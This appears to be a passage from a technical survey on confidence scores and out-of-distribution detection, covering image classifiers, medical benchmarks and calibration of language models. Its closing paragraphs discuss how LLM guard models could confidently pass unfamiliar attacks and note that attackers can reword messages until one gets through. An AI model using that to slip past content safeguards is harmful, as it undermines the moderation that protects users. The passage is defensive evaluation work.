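An operator without outlier samples can still control how often the system raises false alarms:

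1. Collect familiar inputs that were not used in training, from the place where the system will run.
2. Decide what share of familiar inputs people have time to check, for example 1%.
3. Compute the score for each collected input and sort the scores.
4. Set the threshold so that it flags that share.

With 999 inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 1% chance of falling below the threshold. That 1% is an average over possible collections. For one particular collection of 999 inputs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 9,999 inputs, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Several images of the same patient narrow the range less than the same number from different patients.

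This procedure sets the false alarm rate but not the share of outliers caught. An operator can only estimate that share roughly, from tests on several outlier datasets.

The false alarm rate at a fixed threshold stays the same only if the scores of familiar inputs don't shift. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the lowest 1%. If a new camera lowers all scores by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 3.4% of familiar inputs. If it lowers them by a full standard deviation, the threshold flags 9.2%. If the scores rise by half a standard deviation, the rate falls to 0.2%. However, the detector also misses more outliers if their scores have risen too.

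A change in the alarm rate is a reason to investigate, but the inputs can also change while the rate stays steady. For brain scans from a scanner absent from the training data, the MSP had an AUROC of only 55%, so switching to that scanner would hardly affect the number of alarms. The Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 93%, would flag many more of these scans.

To update the threshold, people can check a random sample of recent inputs, remove any outliers and set a new threshold using the rest. Labeling the sample also shows whether the classifier has become less accurate, which people cannot tell from the scores alone. Adjusting the threshold automatically so that it always flags the lowest 1% of recent scores works less well. If a fault then affects 5% of all inputs, the system can flag at most a fifth of the faulty ones.

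### New inputs or wrong answers

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a monitor should flag inputs on which the model fails, not inputs that are merely new. Jaeger and colleagues built their benchmark on a similar view. If a classifier labels 90% of photographs from a new camera correctly, a perfect novelty detector would reject nine correct labels for every wrong one.

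In the surgical videos of *OpenMIBOOD*, for example, the instrument remains clearly visible in frames with "medium" smoke, yet the benchmark rewards a detector for flagging them. The MSP does very badly, with an AUROC of 24%, but its confidence is justified if the network still classifies the instruments correctly. Four of the five videos that supply the smoky test frames were also training videos, whereas the clear test frames come from a new video. The network may therefore be more confident on the smoky frames simply because the surroundings were in its training data.

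*OpenMIBOOD* nevertheless defends testing for such shifts. Medical training data are often scarce, so detecting a change in the images may be more realistic than training a classifier to cope with it. The skin photographs support this to some extent. Purple ink reduced accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9, so failing to detect these marks would matter. But across ink colors, the loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink, so how well a detector picks up a change is an unreliable guide to how much harm the change does.

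The main reply is that a classifier always fails on inputs from new classes. A lung cancer classifier that can output only "adenocarcinoma" or "squamous cell carcinoma" is wrong about every bladder tumor, however confident it is. For these inputs, detecting novelty is the same task as detecting failure, so a detector can't raise the false alarms that occur when it flags shifted images the classifier labeled correctly.

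Counting only wrong answers can also be misleading when some right answers are lucky guesses. The classes "normal" and "Alzheimer's disease" still apply to a CT scan of the brain, but shrinkage of brain tissue is harder to see on CT than on MRI. *OpenMIBOOD* treats these scans as outliers because it would be unreasonable to expect reliable answers. A network that guessed between the two diagnoses would be right about half the time if both were equally common. A test that counted only wrong answers would then penalize a monitor for flagging the lucky guesses, even though a doctor would want all of those scans flagged.

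An operator can use a labeled sample from a new camera or scanner to determine whether the classifier still works well enough to accept its answers. New classes require no such sample, because every accepted answer is an error. The decision is harder for inputs that arrive too rarely for anyone to measure the classifier's accuracy on them. The operator must then either trust an untested answer or pay someone to check it.

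## Language models: token probabilities as a warning signal

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax, so it works like a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens. A multiple-choice question also gives it a short list of answers to choose from, like the short lists of labels used by the text classifiers of 2016 and 2018.

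Suppose a question has four options, and the logits for the next token are 5 for "A", 3 for "B", 2 for "C" and 1 for "D". The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 178.6. Softmax over the four letters gives "A" a probability of 148.4/178.6, or 83.1%, which is the MSP. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, computes confidence this way for 20 language models.

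Other researchers apply softmax to the whole vocabulary. If the exponentials of all the other tokens add up to 50, the probability of "A" falls to 64.9%. Some of the probability outside the four letters may go to harmless openings such as "The answer is", and some to "None of these". Softmax over only the four letters ignores both and divides 100% among the options even if none of them is right, just as a cat-and-dog classifier does when shown an airplane.

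### Right and wrong multiple-choice answers

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They found the answer letter in each response and recorded its probability, computed over the whole vocabulary. The table shows six of the models. OpenAI's interface did not provide logits for the last two.

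| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | – |

The MSP beat the max logit on 10 of the 12 models where the two could be compared, as it usually does for detecting image classifiers' errors. The scores also separated correct answers from incorrect ones better in more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Most models were overconfident, and accuracy had no clear relation to calibration error.

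Plaut and colleagues then let the models decline to answer. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and declining scored zero. With a threshold chosen from only 20 labeled questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2.

All of these models are now obsolete. In tests from 2026, current models varied in how well they ranked their errors, though the correlation would predict that they all do so very well. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models", which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of free text. On 1,273 questions from US medical exams, their AUROC for wrong answers ranged from 76.6% to 90.1%. The table shows how often four of the models were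 wrong when they gave their answer a probability of at least 90%.

| Model | Answers at 90% or more | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 877 | 15 (1.7%) |
| Luna Decisions | 979 | 26 (2.7%) |
| Kev 4B | 199 | 6 (3.0%) |
| Solar Decide Flash | 752 | 96 (12.8%) |

A threshold of 90% would have flagged 134 of JEV's 149 wrong answers, along with 262 right answers. A doctor who checked every flagged answer would find a mistake in about one in three. The same threshold would work much worse for Solar Decide Flash, so an operator can't use one model's threshold for another.

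JEV's probabilities also varied when Freyer and colleagues repeated the same questions. The average change was about 1.5 percentage points, which can be enough to move an answer across the threshold.

These results may not apply to ordinary chat models. Freyer and colleagues did not measure the confidence of the ordinary generative models they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate system in the study, with 96.9% of answers right. The decision models' probabilities come from commercial services and may not be raw softmax values, and JEV's developer says it trained the model to make calibrated decisions. The exam questions are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

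Such accurate models are hard to test because they make so few mistakes. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) could not estimate an AUROC in one case because there were only four errors in each language. Microsoft-Decision-1, a weaker model that made more errors, was markedly overconfident but still had an AUROC of 81.1%. Another weaker model, Laya, gave its answers an average probability of 72% but was right 9.6% of the time.

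The signal can also be weak for a model that in principle suits the task. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports an AUROC of 73.6% in English and 64.8% in Arabic for a Qwen model, and 61.5% in English and 59.5% in Arabic for Jais, a model built for the two languages. Even on the fifth of the questions where Jais was most confident, 43% of its English answers and 53% of its Arabic answers were wrong. The English and Arabic questions were different, which may explain part of the gap between the languages.

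### What preference training does to confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it to follow instructions and produce responses that people prefer. The first stage favors calibrated probabilities, but the second can undo that calibration.

Suppose that, among questions a model can't tell apart, "A" is right 60% of the time and "B" 40%. The usual loss, $-\log p$ for the right answer, is lowest on average when the model gives "A" 60% and "B" 40%. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers "A" with probability $p$, its average reward is

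$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p,$$

which is highest when $p$ is 100%. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, make the same criticism of right-or-wrong rewards, which do not penalize a wrong answer any more for being confident. Preference training rewards what people like instead of what is right, but it has no term that favors honest probabilities either.

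If this training ran to its limit, every answer would have a probability of 100%, and the MSP would be useless. Milder sharpening can make the probabilities too high without changing how the answers rank, which fits what Plaut and colleagues found in chat models.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base models with their chat versions on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model assigns to an option and how often options with that probability are right.

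| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

Every chat model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. Most of the increase in calibration error came from chat training. Putting the question in a chat format added only 2.7 points on average.

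The chat versions had gone through several kinds of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model. A version trained to imitate example responses stayed fairly well calibrated. After further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the model was clearly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same difference between copies of a Qwen3 model trained on identical data.

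Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. Post-training improved both the calibration and the error ranking of Qwen3 models. But they asked for a short explanation before the answer and averaged the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used only the answer letters' probabilities. Tao and colleagues also excluded responses in the wrong format, which were 17% of the total across their 80 models. Base models aren't trained to follow such instructions, so the two studies probably measured different things.

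The effect on ranking is therefore less certain than the effect on calibration. Plaut and colleagues tested only chat models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured only calibration, and Tao and colleagues measured ranking with a different score. A cleaner test would be to compute the AUROC of the answer letter's probability on the same questions before and after preference training.

Asking a chat model how sure it is introduces another bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier response or as something the user had written, then asked whether it was correct. The models gave "true" a probability 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

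### Many words, one answer

In free text, an answer has many token probabilities instead of one. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them. If the answer $y$ to a question $x$ has the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, its sequence likelihood is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A sequence's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 99%, the likelihood is 95% for five tokens and 37% for a hundred. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 99% in both cases. But the mean can hide a single improbable token. Suppose a hundred-token answer contains a doubtful date with a probability of 30%, and every other token has a probability of 99.9%. The likelihood is 27%, but the geometric mean is 98.7%, almost the same as in the first two cases.

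The second difficulty is that one meaning has many wordings. If a model is equally likely to reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", no single reply has a likelihood above 33%, although they all give the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure uncertainty over meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
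2. Use a language model to check each pair of answers. If each implies the other, put them in the same group.
3. Add up the likelihoods of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. If the likelihoods are unavailable, use each group's share of the ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities, and flag the answer if it is high.

Suppose ten replies about the capital of France all mean Paris, in three wordings that occur four, three and three times. The entropy over wordings is 1.09, but the entropy over meanings is zero. If the model is then asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and replies "KRAS G12C" six times and "KRAS G12D" four times, both entropies are 0.67. Only the entropy over meanings correctly ranks the second question as more doubtful.

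Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for an entropy measure that did not account for meaning. A classifier trained on the models' internal features reached 68.7% and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers agree and the entropy is zero. The method also works less well for longer answers, because two long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) points out that if every answer forms its own group, the version based on shares always gives the same value, $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for ten answers. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues instead split the text into claims, wrote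 questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

### Is the simple score good enough?

Farquhar and colleagues used a baseline entropy that averages over several sampled answers and corrects for length. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue that the likelihood of a single answer is a better baseline. They let the model choose the most likely token at every step and multiply the probabilities, without correcting for length. In their experiments, this matched or beat methods that need more computation, including semantic entropy.

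The justification for the score resembles Chow's rule. If an outcome counts as right only when it is the most likely sequence, the expected error is one minus that sequence's probability. This treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes, so the argument concerns exact wording, not whether the answer is true. Choosing the top token at each step can also miss the most likely sequence. The case for the score therefore rests on its good experimental results.

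Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three models. Sequence likelihood had one of the highest average AUROCs and takes little compute, but its rank varied a lot from test to test. No score was reliable in every test, but two more elaborate ones were steadier than sequence likelihood. One checks whether alternative tokens would change the meaning of a claim, and the other combines sequence likelihood with the disagreement between samples.

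On one task, the models had to stick to documents they had been given. For Llama 2 13B, the best warning sign was response length, with an AUROC of 75%. Unsupported statements appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Within groups of similar length, sequence likelihood still helped identify unsupported responses from a Mistral model but was near or below chance for both Llama models.

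Scores based on distance from typical text did worst. The Mahalanobis distance, which did well on medical images, was among the bottom five scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false statement does not have to look unusual, because it comes from the same model as true statements.

The models in this comparison date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the ranking may be different for current ones. Tao and colleagues have somewhat newer evidence from multiple-choice questions. For Qwen3-32B, the AUROC was 68.8% for average token probability and 81.7% for agreement with ten further samples. Sampling is often the only option because some companies don't reveal token probabilities.

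When a model reasons at length before answering and writes "so the answer must be B", the high probability of "B" as the final token may reflect little more than the model repeating itself. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling 50 complete responses and measuring how often the final answers agreed. For base models, this agreement matched accuracy well when they answered directly. When they reasoned first on math problems, agreement was lower than their accuracy, because the most common answer was nearly always right even when only a modest share of the samples gave it.

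### What is out-of-distribution for a language model?

An image classifier's training set usually has a known list of classes, so researchers can check whether a test object belongs to one of them. But a large language model's training data may include much of the public internet, and developers often don't disclose it. A question about an obscure disease might be new to the model, or the training data might contain that exact question and its answer. Researchers often can't tell which, so they use "out-of-distribution" in several senses.

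Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only where test questions match the training data, so that the answers a model learned to predict are also the ones that count as right. TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, fails this condition because the training text covers its topics but often repeats the misconceptions. Plaut and colleagues' results suggest that the MSP still has some value as a warning signal on such questions. Its average AUROC on TruthfulQA was 66.6%, close to the 68.5% on general exam questions.

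Another approach, which Agnimo and colleagues used in one of their tasks, is to ask the model about invented entities and check whether it rejects the false premise. This test doesn't require knowing the training data, though a made-up name can still resemble real ones. The ranking of scores on this task agreed only weakly from one model to another.

The clearest definition is available when a developer fine-tunes a general model on a narrower dataset, such as questions from a bank's customers. The fine-tuning data are known, so anything outside them can count as OOD. Andi Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text by comparing its likelihood under the fine-tuned model and under the original:

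$$\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{original}}(x).$$

Suppose a question about a mortgage has log-likelihoods of −20 under the fine-tuned model and −35 under the original, and a short question about cooking has −15 and −12. The fine-tuned model alone would rank the cooking question as more familiar, mainly because it is short. Subtracting the original model's log-likelihood from the fine-tuned model's gives 15 for the mortgage question and −3 for the cooking question, which correctly ranks the mortgage question as more familiar. The original model serves as the outlier density in the earlier theory, so no one has to collect outliers. Andi Zhang and colleagues report that the method worked on near and far OOD data, on spam, and on questions outside a system's field.

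Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested common detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, with and without fine-tuning. They found that the models' internal features spread more evenly in all directions than those of smaller language models such as BERT, so results from those older models may not carry over to LLaMA. These LLaMA models are now several generations old, and results from them may not carry over to newer models either.

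Both methods detect a change of topic or type of text, which is useful for a chatbot with a narrow job, but they don't show whether an answer is right. A general model may answer the cooking question correctly, and a fine-tuned one can still get the mortgage question wrong.

Guard models are a more safety-critical case. These are classifiers, often language models themselves, that label a user's message "safe" or "unsafe" before a chat model responds to it. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) studies how well their confidence matches their accuracy. But good calibration on familiar kinds of messages would not show that a guard model becomes less confident on a new kind of attack. It could be right on 99% of the familiar messages it labels with 99% confidence, and still label the new attack "safe" with 99% confidence.

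There is little evidence on whether guard models' softmax scores flag unfamiliar attacks. A useful test would exclude whole families of attacks from the guard's training data and count how many of those attacks the guard confidently labels "safe". Even this test could overestimate the guard's reliability, because attackers can keep rewording a message until it gets through.
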